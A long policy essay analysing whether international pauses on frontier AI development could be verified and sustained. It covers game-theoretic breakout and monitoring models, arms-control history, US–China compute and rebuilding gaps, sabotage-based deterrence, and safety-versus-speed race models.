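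Catching up takes so long because the follower has less left to copy as the gap narrows. Suppose the gap is 100 points. At first the follower gains about 17 points a month, 13 of them from diffusion. When half the gap is left, it gains about 10 a month. Near the end it gains only the three or four points a month that come from its own research.

That calculation holds the follower's research speed constant, but companies may keep installing chips for permitted work throughout the pause. Gan assumes each country's computing power doubles every six months. Since extra compute has diminishing returns, the follower's research would be twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Putting those speeds into the formula cuts the catch-up time to about eight months after one year and five months after two. Gan's fuller simulation, in which better models also speed up research, gives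 8.61 and 5.74 months.

So if both countries comply for two years and the capability gap doesn't change, the leader ends up with less than half its original time to respond. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raises a similar concern, and calls the compute that builds up under an agreement "dry tinder".

### When cheating pays

Gan then asks whether each government would comply. The table gives the value of each outcome to the government making the choice, before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

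| | Rival complies | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| We comply | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| We advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling what happens afterwards, and the costs of developing AI or waiting. They also include an assumed chance of catastrophe, which rises from 10 per cent when both comply to 40 per cent when both advance.

In the earlier table for Schelling's argument, a government rebuilt only out of fear. In Gan's table, a government would cheat even if it were sure that its rival would comply, because cheating gets it 3.2 and complying gets it 2.5. Without monitoring, advancing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and each gets 1.0.

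The cheater gets 3.2 only if its rival fails to respond in time. If the rival finds out early enough and restarts, both get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible here because a government that catches a cheater gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. In Gan's terms, the threat is credible only if the share of control the government recovers is worth more than the extra development costs and risk of a race.

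This condition could easily fail. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, if the chance of catastrophe when both countries advance were above about 53 per cent, a government that caught its rival advancing would do better to keep waiting, and the rival could ignore its threat to advance too. Weaponless deterrence has this problem with any technology that its owners also fear.

### How much monitoring both sides would pay for

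A successful cheater gains 0.7 compared with complying, and one caught in time loses 1.5. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or 32 per cent.

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover an ongoing violation. At *m* = 0.05, for instance, they would take 20 months on average to find one. The chance of a discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ (xi) and uses it to measure the temptation to break out. Deterrence requires

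*m* ≥ ξ / *w*

Each country must also gain at least as much from cooperating as it loses to monitoring. Cooperating instead of racing adds 1.5 to each country's payoff (2.5 − 1.0), and Gan assumes that monitoring subtracts 27*m*, so *m* can be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
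|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation can be sustained only through month 18.9, less than a third of the way through the five-year pause in Plan A.

"Supportable" means only that complying would be rational for a government that expected its rival to comply. A government that expected its rival to race would still do better to race. Schelling's fear could therefore break the agreement even in its first year, when monitoring is cheap enough to remove the temptation.

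### A deterred breakout would usually succeed

Even a 32 per cent chance of timely detection deters cheating, because a cheater would lose about twice as much from the end of the agreement as it would gain from a successful breakout. But a government that tried anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

More monitoring would help only a little at the costs Gan uses. If both countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on inspection, a breakout on the first day would still succeed 51 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires, and would cost each country about 5.2 for a gain of 1.5.

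An agreement at Gan's threshold would usually fail the American standard of effective verification, which demanded timely detection. It would depend on the cheater weighing the odds as Gan does, but a leader who overrated the programme's secrecy or badly wanted to win might weigh them differently. If a government valued a successful breakout at 4.0 instead of 3.2, the critical window would be about 12.5 months, and the agreement couldn't work even on its first day.

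### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time. The table gives the last month of a planned 36-month pause in which cooperation is supportable.

| Change to the main example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| Restarting takes two months instead of no time | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
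| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | never starts |
| The leader expects 55 per cent of control in an open race instead of half | 10.8 |

The figure for cheaper monitoring is close to the end of the pause. After month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, so Gan's game no longer applies.

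Restarting quickly matters a great deal, because a two-month delay makes the agreement end eight months sooner. A government could lose two months before work on the chips began, and Britain nearly lost that much time with the French dossier in 1933.

Deadlines for inspectors would also have to get shorter during the pause. Suppose a treaty required them to find a violation within a year and they found one after ten months. If the breakout began on the first day of the pause, they would have two months to spare. If it began a year into the pause, the follower would have overtaken the leader after 8.61 months, before the inspectors found the violation.

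Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's example, it raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, which reduces the temptation to cheat and makes both countries willing to pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months. Inspectors would also have to check the safety programme, but Gan calculates that matched research still helps unless these checks raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

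A country has less time to respond when its rival is more evenly matched. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that at Gan's baseline cost, but an agreement could start at half that cost.

If the countries are also equal in capability, the cheater is ahead as soon as it makes any progress, so the window as defined so far is zero. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. Gan finds that if a cheater needed as much progress for a decisive lead as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, cooperation would be supportable until month 12.4. If six months' worth of progress were enough, cooperation would never be supportable.

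### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The project doesn't explain how it arrived at either figure. Scher and colleagues put the catch-up time at around six months. If they are right, the window is shorter than 6.89 months from the beginning and, with Gan's other numbers, no agreement could start.

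The period in which cooperation is possible also depends on the assumed risks. Gan replaced the assumed chances of catastrophe with the much higher ones from the AI scenario that the paper simulates, in which a race from the start ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At that level of risk, the leader would rather wait than answer a breakout, so its threat to respond is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes a later race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4. In a milder version of the scenario, the threat is credible immediately, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the agreement lasts about three days.

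The leader might cheat too. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond, although growing compute would speed up a secret programme in either country. If the leader's programme sped up in this way, and its breakout became decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the agreement would end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

The most doubtful assumption is that overtaking the leader's frozen models would be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full 36 months does overtake it. But once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research is only about 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI better than top human experts, in month 39.6. The follower's lead matters only if it can use it before then,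 for instance to launch a cyberattack or extract concessions. Gan acknowledges that the follower's breakout wouldn't be decisive if "decisive" meant reaching that level of AI first.

The model also assumes that every alarm is true. False alarms are a large part of Schelling's worry, because a mistaken report could lead a country to restart even though its rival is innocent. Leaving them out probably makes monitoring look safer than it is.

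The paper is a preprint that nobody appears to have replicated. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of it. A reader can confirm the critical window with a calculator, but the catch-up times of 8.61 and 5.74 months depend on the code.

The general direction of the result is much easier to believe than the dates. If a cheater can research faster each year while its target stands still, it will need less time to reach the target. A ceiling on the total number of chips would slow this trend, but wouldn't stop it entirely if permitted research kept producing better algorithms. Gan's model doesn't include better algorithms as a separate source of progress during a pause.

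### When inspection threatens the country it inspects

Gan measures the burden of monitoring by the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, suspect that the budget for inspectors rarely prevents an agreement, since inspection is cheap compared with an arms race or a war. They think the main obstacle is that inspection reveals a country's weaknesses to a rival.

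In their model, one state might arm secretly and another wants to check. Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements. If inspections revealed only whether the inspected state was complying, that state could safely allow as much access as the other side wanted, so some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slow the response.

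This seems to contradict Gan's result that a short window can make agreement impossible. The two results are consistent if monitoring has a cost. If monitoring were nearly free, Gan's critical window would shrink almost to nothing. By Coe and Vaynman's argument, governments might limit monitoring to protect military secrets long before they ran out of money for it.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet continued to obstruct inspectors. They attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. For a thorough inspection, the teams would have had to search his palaces and question staff from the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. Almost all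 the visits Iraq obstructed involved such places. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could see a battleship under construction, so nobody had to admit inspectors. An aircraft factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers, and inspectors would have had to go inside to tell which it was making. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want France to find out.

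The United States and the Soviet Union later found a way around the problem for medium-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it couldn't accept them itself. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited inspections instead. These used a sensor outside a missile plant, which could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

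AI data centres look more like the aircraft factory than the battleship. They are large and visible, but the same chips may serve customers, military programmes and intelligence agencies. Daley points out that inspectors checking how a cluster is used could also learn how fast a country can mobilize its compute and which sites its security agencies depend on. Special hardware might confirm that a run stayed below a limit without revealing anything else, much as the missile sensor did. In Daley's view, it is still conjecture that this would work against a determined government.

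Better technology may not settle the matter. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools such as small satellites and AI can improve espionage as well as monitoring. A government that lets inspectors collect only dull technical records might still worry about what a rival's future AI could infer from them.

Governments also disagree about how much inspection is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley observes that neither number came from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Opponents of an AI treaty could similarly demand a detection rate they knew the other side would never accept.

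Iran shows what can happen when a country decides that inspection is too dangerous. Coe and Vaynman noted in 2019 that the nuclear deal gave inspectors close access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to military bases, where they might have learned things useful for an attack. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), attacks on Iran have since twice followed findings by the UN's nuclear inspectors, in June 2025 and February 2026. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for the strikes, and has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. In November 2026 the inspectors couldn't say where 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was, so outsiders can no longer calculate Iran's breakout time with much confidence.

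A long pause in AI development could push a government towards the same decision. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout roughly doubles within two years. If that means more inspections in more buildings, a country that at first accepted them might come to see them as a threat, even if it had no plans to cheat.

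## Unequal rebuilding speed and the incentive to strike first

Two countries with the same ceilings and inspections would be equal under a deep limit, but they might be very unequal the day after it collapsed if one could rebuild much faster than the other. A government deciding whether to sign, stay or cheat has to consider both situations.

### Three months against nine

Suppose one country, Fast, needs three months to rebuild a forgone AI capability, and another, Slow, needs nine. If either starts in secret, the other starts as soon as it notices.

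| What happens | Fast finishes | Slow finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start on the same day | month 3 | month 9 | Fast is alone for 6 months |
| Fast starts in secret, Slow notices after 2 months | month 3 | month 11 | Fast is alone for 8 months |
| Slow starts in secret, Fast notices after 2 months | month 5 | month 9 | Fast is alone for 4 months |
| Slow starts in secret, Fast notices after 6 months | month 9 | month 9 | a tie |
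| Slow starts in secret, Fast notices only at the end | month 12 | month 9 | Slow is alone for 3 months |

Inspection protects Fast much more than Slow. Fast suffers no decisive loss as long as inspectors find Slow's programme within six months, but Slow is in trouble even if they find Fast's on the first day.

Slow could try to make up the difference by cheating early, but it would have to hide the cheating for more than six months to gain any lead. A strike might look better, because if an attack on Fast's data centres added eight months to its rebuilding time, Slow would finish two months ahead even if both started on the same day. Slow could also refuse to sign the agreement until it had closed some of the gap, which makes sense if the gap is shrinking, but a growing gap gives it a reason to sign soon.

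Fast can leave the agreement openly and still win the race, so it can use the threat of leaving as leverage in other disputes. It would also have six months after finishing to attack Slow's unfinished programme, as Kahn feared. If Slow's leaders expect such an attack, they have a further reason to strike first.

Unequal speed can also calm a crisis. In the invented payoffs used earlier for Schelling's argument, a government did better to wait only if it thought its rival was at least 60 per cent likely to wait too. Fast can respond in time after waiting, so suppose being late is worth 4 to it instead of 0, and a race is worth 6 instead of 3. Fast should then wait if it thinks Slow is more than 50 per cent likely to wait. Slow gains little from joining a race it will lose. If a race is worth only 1 to Slow, it should wait if it thinks the chance that Fast will wait is above a third. Both countries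 therefore have less reason to start out of fear. But if Fast values rebuilding alone at 11, more than the 10 it gets from peace, it does better to break out whatever Slow does.

### Kahn's mobilization war

A country could lose what Kahn called a mobilization war without any fighting, because the side that built up faster could block its diplomatic and military moves. Kahn thought governments should prepare for such a war in peacetime by researching how to build up quickly and writing orders in advance to start or stop the buildup. He cited Germany between the world wars as an example of such research.

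Kahn applied this to tank turrets, in a passage that Ford cites. The best turret for the M-60 tank was a single casting, which only a few foundries could make. A turret in several pieces would be slightly worse, but factories almost anywhere could cast the parts, so a country in a hurry would get many more tanks.

Mazarr favoured virtual arsenals but thought unequal reaction times might be their most serious problem. He worried that a state "sprinting out of the reconstitution starting gates" could gain enormous leverage from a handful of weapons. Ford expects countries to respond with an arms race in speed, which he calls a "racing race". They would start that race from unequal positions. Russia keeps remanufacturing its warheads, while the United States built its own once and then maintained them, so Russia can probably make far more plutonium cores a year than the United States can.

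A reconstitution race in AI could go on without violating a ban on large training runs. A government might store spare network equipment, favour chips that several factories could make, or pay for training software that runs on any hardware. Each has an innocent commercial use, so a rival would have trouble objecting.

### The United States and China in 2026

The United States has far more installed AI chips than China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Those shares would give the United States roughly 12.3 million H100 equivalents and China 1.7 million. Perhaps a third of China's chips were smuggled in, though Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 290,000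 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

This seven-to-one lead would matter less in a restart than it seems. Suppose each country could somehow join half its chips into one network to repeat a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the working speed assumed earlier, the United States would need 2.4 days and China 17, a difference of about two weeks.

The gap is much wider between individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 had the 1.4 million H100 equivalents its owner was aiming for, Horinger would have 98,000. The same run would take ten days at Colossus 2 and 148 at Horinger, so China would be about four and a half months behind unless it could train across several sites. The gap also grows with the size of the run. A run ten times as large would take about three and a half months at Colossus 2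 and four years at Horinger.

New chips increase the American advantage. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a similar figure, putting the computing power of Huawei's output at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor.

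Chinese factories are also slower. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a JP Morgan estimate that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC takes about three months for similar chips. These numbers are close to the nine and three months in the example, but they measure only one step of rebuilding.

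TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, so the American advantage depends partly on factories close to China. A war over Taiwan could shut those factories down. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply shocks.

China's advantage is in building. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the finances of data centres and found that how long it took to get electricity mattered more than electricity prices or taxes. *US vs China*, an anonymous compilation and so a weak source, claims that a shortage of power limits American growth in ways it doesn't limit China's. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that China is already ahead of America in deploying infrastructure and in most advanced manufacturing.

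There is little evidence on people. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, cites The Economist for the claim that the two countries lead the world in top AI research. A count of researchers by country wouldn't show how many had recently run a large training job, which is the experience a government rebuilding in a hurry would need.

The estimates given earlier put China's models four to eight months behind America's. *US vs China* cites Stanford's index as showing a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the best American and Chinese models, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023.

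The value of each advantage depends on how long rebuilding takes:

| Resource | Who is ahead | In a restart of weeks | In a rebuilding of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | United States | very important | less important as new chips arrive |
| New chips | United States, using Taiwanese factories | almost irrelevant | very important |
| Power for new sites | probably China | almost irrelevant | very important |
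| Experienced researchers | unclear | very important | less important, since new people can learn |
| Existing models | United States, by months | important if one side kept better weights | less important as methods spread |

### How a long halt could change the order

A long halt could shrink the American lead even if China gained no chips. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 each year, then after five years the same training run would take 1.4 days at Colossus 2 and 19 days at Horinger. The gap in training time would fall from 137 days to 18.

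Chips made during the halt could change which of the two countries would rebuild faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that rate, the chips in place when a treaty was signed would make up only a ninth of the total two years later, and who had built the rest would matter much more. If the treaty stopped chip production, the American lead in installed chips would last until they wore out.

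Restrictions on chip research could also help Huawei catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, because Nvidia keeps improving. It projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing per unit of memory rises from nearly threefold to ninefold. Nvidia would therefore still have about a hundred times Huawei's total computing power in 2028. But the MIRI draft would restrict research on more efficient AI chips. If Nvidia had to stop improving its chips, Huawei would only have to match their existing performance, though it would still lack the advanced machines that TSMC uses to print smaller circuits.

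Plan A would deliberately narrow the gap between the United States and China. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, gives the plan's figures for each country's share of the world's computing power. The US share would fall from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent by 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 per cent. Companies would also have to publish their algorithms, so China would catch up in algorithms too. The critique's author broadly supports the plan but thinks China's industrial strength could let it easily win a race that began after the plan collapsed.

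Expecting this would give an American government a reason to leave early, while it was still Fast, and would make a Chinese government more patient.

### What a lead of months would be worth

A country might gain a great deal from six months alone at the frontier, or almost nothing. The argument for a large gain rests mainly on AI that can do AI research. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. Under Plan A, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes such an explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040, so even a three-week lead might be enough for a large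 gain.

This argument assumes that software research can speed itself up without running short of chips for experiments. Forethought acknowledges that a shortage of computing power might prevent an explosion today. If it does, Plan A's extra chips would create a new danger. The argument is weaker for the MIRI halt if the stock of chips grows slowly.

A leader might also use a lead of weeks to launch cyberattacks on its rival's rebuilding, and so extend the lead to years. The Hugging Face incident showed that current models can break into a company's computers. A military network or an isolated training cluster would be harder to break into, and under the MIRI draft the rival would still have its old models to help with defence.

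Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations, and that the United States and its allies must stay ahead. Anthropic sells frontier models, so it isn't neutral. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says American policymakers and think tanks commonly believe that whoever first reaches something like human-level general AI will win, but it disputes that belief.

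The best reason to doubt that a short lead would be decisive is that both countries have nuclear weapons. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability. To coerce a nuclear power, the leader would have to find its submarines, disable its command system or build a defence against its missiles, and then trust the result enough to risk its own cities. Six months is very little time to do this, unless the leader's AI is far more capable than any built before the treaty. Fearon does expect AI to make other weapons of mass destruction easier to get and to weaken societies from within, and nuclear retaliation is poorly suited to dealing with either.

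Armed forces also take time to adopt a new technology. OpenAI's *International Security* lists inventions that shifted military power, including the marine chronometer, the telegraph and the steamship. All of them took years or decades to spread through fleets and armies. Software can spread much faster, but factories still have to build new drones and missiles.

A leader might not keep its lead either. Astral Codex Ten argues that most AI advances in one of the two countries quickly spread to the other or are stolen. In the example, if Slow stole Fast's weights in month 3 and had them running a month later, Fast's lead would last one month instead of six. But Fast would presumably guard its weights better in a crisis than companies do now.

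Some governments may not want the lead very much. Chan (2026) testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI across the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They might still fear what the United States would do with AGI.

A lead that only restored the old frontier would therefore probably not be decisive between nuclear powers. A lead in automated research might be, and the case that it would be gets stronger as chips accumulate. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, thinks the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before decisive AI exists, because governments may miscalculate. She concludes that faster development could make the world more stable. Prolonging that uncertainty is a real drawback of a deep limit. But racing would end it only by revealing what the technology can do, which a deep limit is meant to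 avoid.

### Sabotage as preemption

A country too slow to win the race might still be able to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, by anything from covert interference with training to physical damage. They would do this because the leader might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use the AI to threaten them. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate.

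Sabotage suits Slow because it doesn't require matching Fast's chips or engineers. If Slow can delay Fast by six months, the race is even, and breaking a training cluster is much easier than building one. A government that expected sabotage might also decide that a secret sprint wasn't worth the expense.

MAIM has a weakness as a way to keep a deep limit in place, because an attack that can stop a race can also win it for the attacker. Suppose Slow attacks Fast's data centres and says it only wants to preserve the agreement. Fast can't tell whether Slow will now rebuild on its own undamaged sites. Fast would be prudent to disperse its chips in peacetime and prepare to attack Slow's, but both steps would look like plans for breakout.

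A failed attack could also start the race it was meant to prevent. MIRI expects states to sabotage any forbidden project they discover. But if those states have their own chips and aren't sure they can stop the project, MIRI thinks they may instead abandon the agreement and join the race.

Plan A tries to make sabotage reliable by arranging it in advance. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other. If either country cheated, the other could cut off the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

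Forethought doubts that the victim of cheating would strike the cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could choose between a race in which both countries kept their data centres and a strike after which both lost them. The logic of nuclear deterrence would lead China to spare the American sites so that its own survived. A strike also wouldn't help China catch up, because the United States could have copied its weights and research elsewhere first. Each country would still have some chips in storage, in the same ratio as before the deal, so a strike would take China from more than half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth.

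China would therefore have to fear uncontrolled AI enough to wreck much of its own economy. The leaders who signed might fear it that much, but their successors might not. As one remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm catastrophic. A restart would lead to war even more automatically than mobilization did under the German plan in 1914.

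Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that exposed data centres invite a first strike. This seems right whenever one country can destroy the other's sites and protect its own. The arrangement is safer if both countries would reliably lose their data centres after a strike by either, but then, by Forethought's argument, neither may want to strike even if the other cheats.

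### Making the rebuilding times more equal

The obvious remedy is to set unequal limits, so that Fast keeps less than Slow. If the United States could have no site larger than Horinger, both countries would need 148 days for the old run, ignoring differences in software and skill. The United States would have to give up 93 per cent of its largest site's capacity.

Friedman points out that a deal that kept the American lead would look like containment to Beijing, and a deal that ended it would be unacceptable in Washington. Under Plan A, the gap would narrow while the deal lasted, but if the deal failed, the parties would try to restore the old gap in computing power. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the parties should then destroy the data centres built since the deal began, so that the race returned to roughly where it had stood. This would reassure a leading country that feared falling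 behind if it signed, but the trailing country would know that if the deal collapsed, it would again be far behind in computing power, even if it kept the published algorithms.

Negotiators would also struggle to work out what counted as equal. Ford thinks a treaty could hardly standardise rebuilding times even for nuclear weapons, because those times depend on secret designs, military procedures and money. Mazarr suspected that dictatorships might rebuild faster than democracies, since no legislature could obstruct them. Differences in chips and private algorithms would make the comparison harder still for AI. Kahn warned that a single experiment could give one side a technological lead, and a discovery in one laboratory could make a negotiated ratio worthless.

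Delays help only if they slow Fast more than its rival. As with Schelling's schedules, adding the same delay to both rebuilding times leaves the gap unchanged. Adding six months to Fast's time alone would close the gap, but Fast would have to accept a handicap.

A delay would be easier to accept if it ran alongside each country's own preparations. If both had to wait a year for the same essential part, each could do its other work in the meantime, and both would finish in month 12. Neither would need a special rule, although Fast would still give up its advantage.

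The MIRI draft also delays withdrawal by requiring a state that gives notice of withdrawal to spend the next twelve months helping to neutralise its large clusters. If two states both obeyed this rule, they would leave with much more equal capacities, but a government that wanted to win a race would expel the inspectors instead.

The parties could also agree on staggered restart dates. If Slow, which needs nine months to rebuild, began in month 0 and Fast, which needs three, began in month 6, both would be ready in month 9. This could work well for a treaty that ended on schedule, with inspectors watching both programmes. In a crisis, Fast would have to do nothing for six months while its rival rebuilt. It could wait safely at first. The danger would come near month 6, when Fast would have no time to spare and Slow would have to worry that Fast had already started.

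## Safety shortcuts in a hurried AI programme

The winner of a nuclear rearmament race would at least control the weapons it had built. A government that hurried past the old AI frontier might win the race and then lose control of its own system, which would endanger its own people as well as its rival's.

A hurried programme is most likely to skip work that delays a model without making it more capable. OpenAI spent its 2026 pauses largely on isolating its systems and improving its monitoring, and a government that feared it was behind might skip both.

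The first atomic bomb raised a similar fear. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount that the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He privately urged the American government to delay while scientists did more calculations and tests. The calculations made this look improbable, but Teller kept worrying until the test was over. Uncertainty about Germany's progress had made American officials favour speed, and they kept hurrying even after Germany surrendered, two months before the test.

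### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, a disaster hits everyone.

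A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

The table works out the chance of disaster from the model's formulas, depending on what the teams know about capability.

| Teams | μ | *e* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
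|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A larger μ makes the race safer, because precautions then slow a team only a little compared with the differences in skill between teams. Less enmity between teams also makes it safer. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'.

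Knowing the size of the lead can make a race more dangerous. Suppose that two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) both know that one is ahead by 0.1. If the leader took full precautions, the follower could overtake it by being slightly more than 0.1 less careful. The leader would then cut its own precautions, and the follower would cut further. This stops when the leader's safety falls to 0.1, because the follower could then draw level only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain. The leader wins, with a 90 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, the chance would be 50 per cent.

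A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners mainly when that capability is low, so disaster is likely only when every team is weak. Teams that also know their rivals' capabilities take large risks whenever they are closely matched, however skilled they are.

Under a deep limit, making two countries' rebuilding times equal reduces the incentive to strike first, but if the agreement collapses anyway, they would enter the race knowing they were equal, which in this model is when they are most careless. Each would learn from inspectors' reports how close the other was. But inspectors also make a race less likely to start, so this isn't a good reason to do without them.

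### How much a small lead matters

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide who wins. Research usually involves some luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues add it to the model through a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. If two states are equally capable and one reduces its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent when *m* is 2, and to 73 per cent when *m* is 10.

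For two states that know they are exactly equal, solving the model gives

safety = 2 / (*m* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

With *e* at 1, the risk of disaster is zero when *m* is 2, 50 per cent when *m* is 4 and 80 per cent when *m* is 10. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains too little to justify the danger.

Luck also changes how information affects safety. In the main example, where *e* is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. The benefit arises because states compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart.

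Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology repeats an existing one, and low when researchers are still looking for a method that works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily on the bomb project.

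A race back to the old AI frontier would probably be decisive, because the engineers would know the steps. But people would already have used AI systems of that kind, so shortcuts would do less harm. Going well past the old frontier would be more dangerous but less predictable. The worst case in the race models requires a government that is confident it knows how to get that far. Such confidence is more likely if researchers have spent the halt collecting promising methods that they weren't allowed to test at scale.

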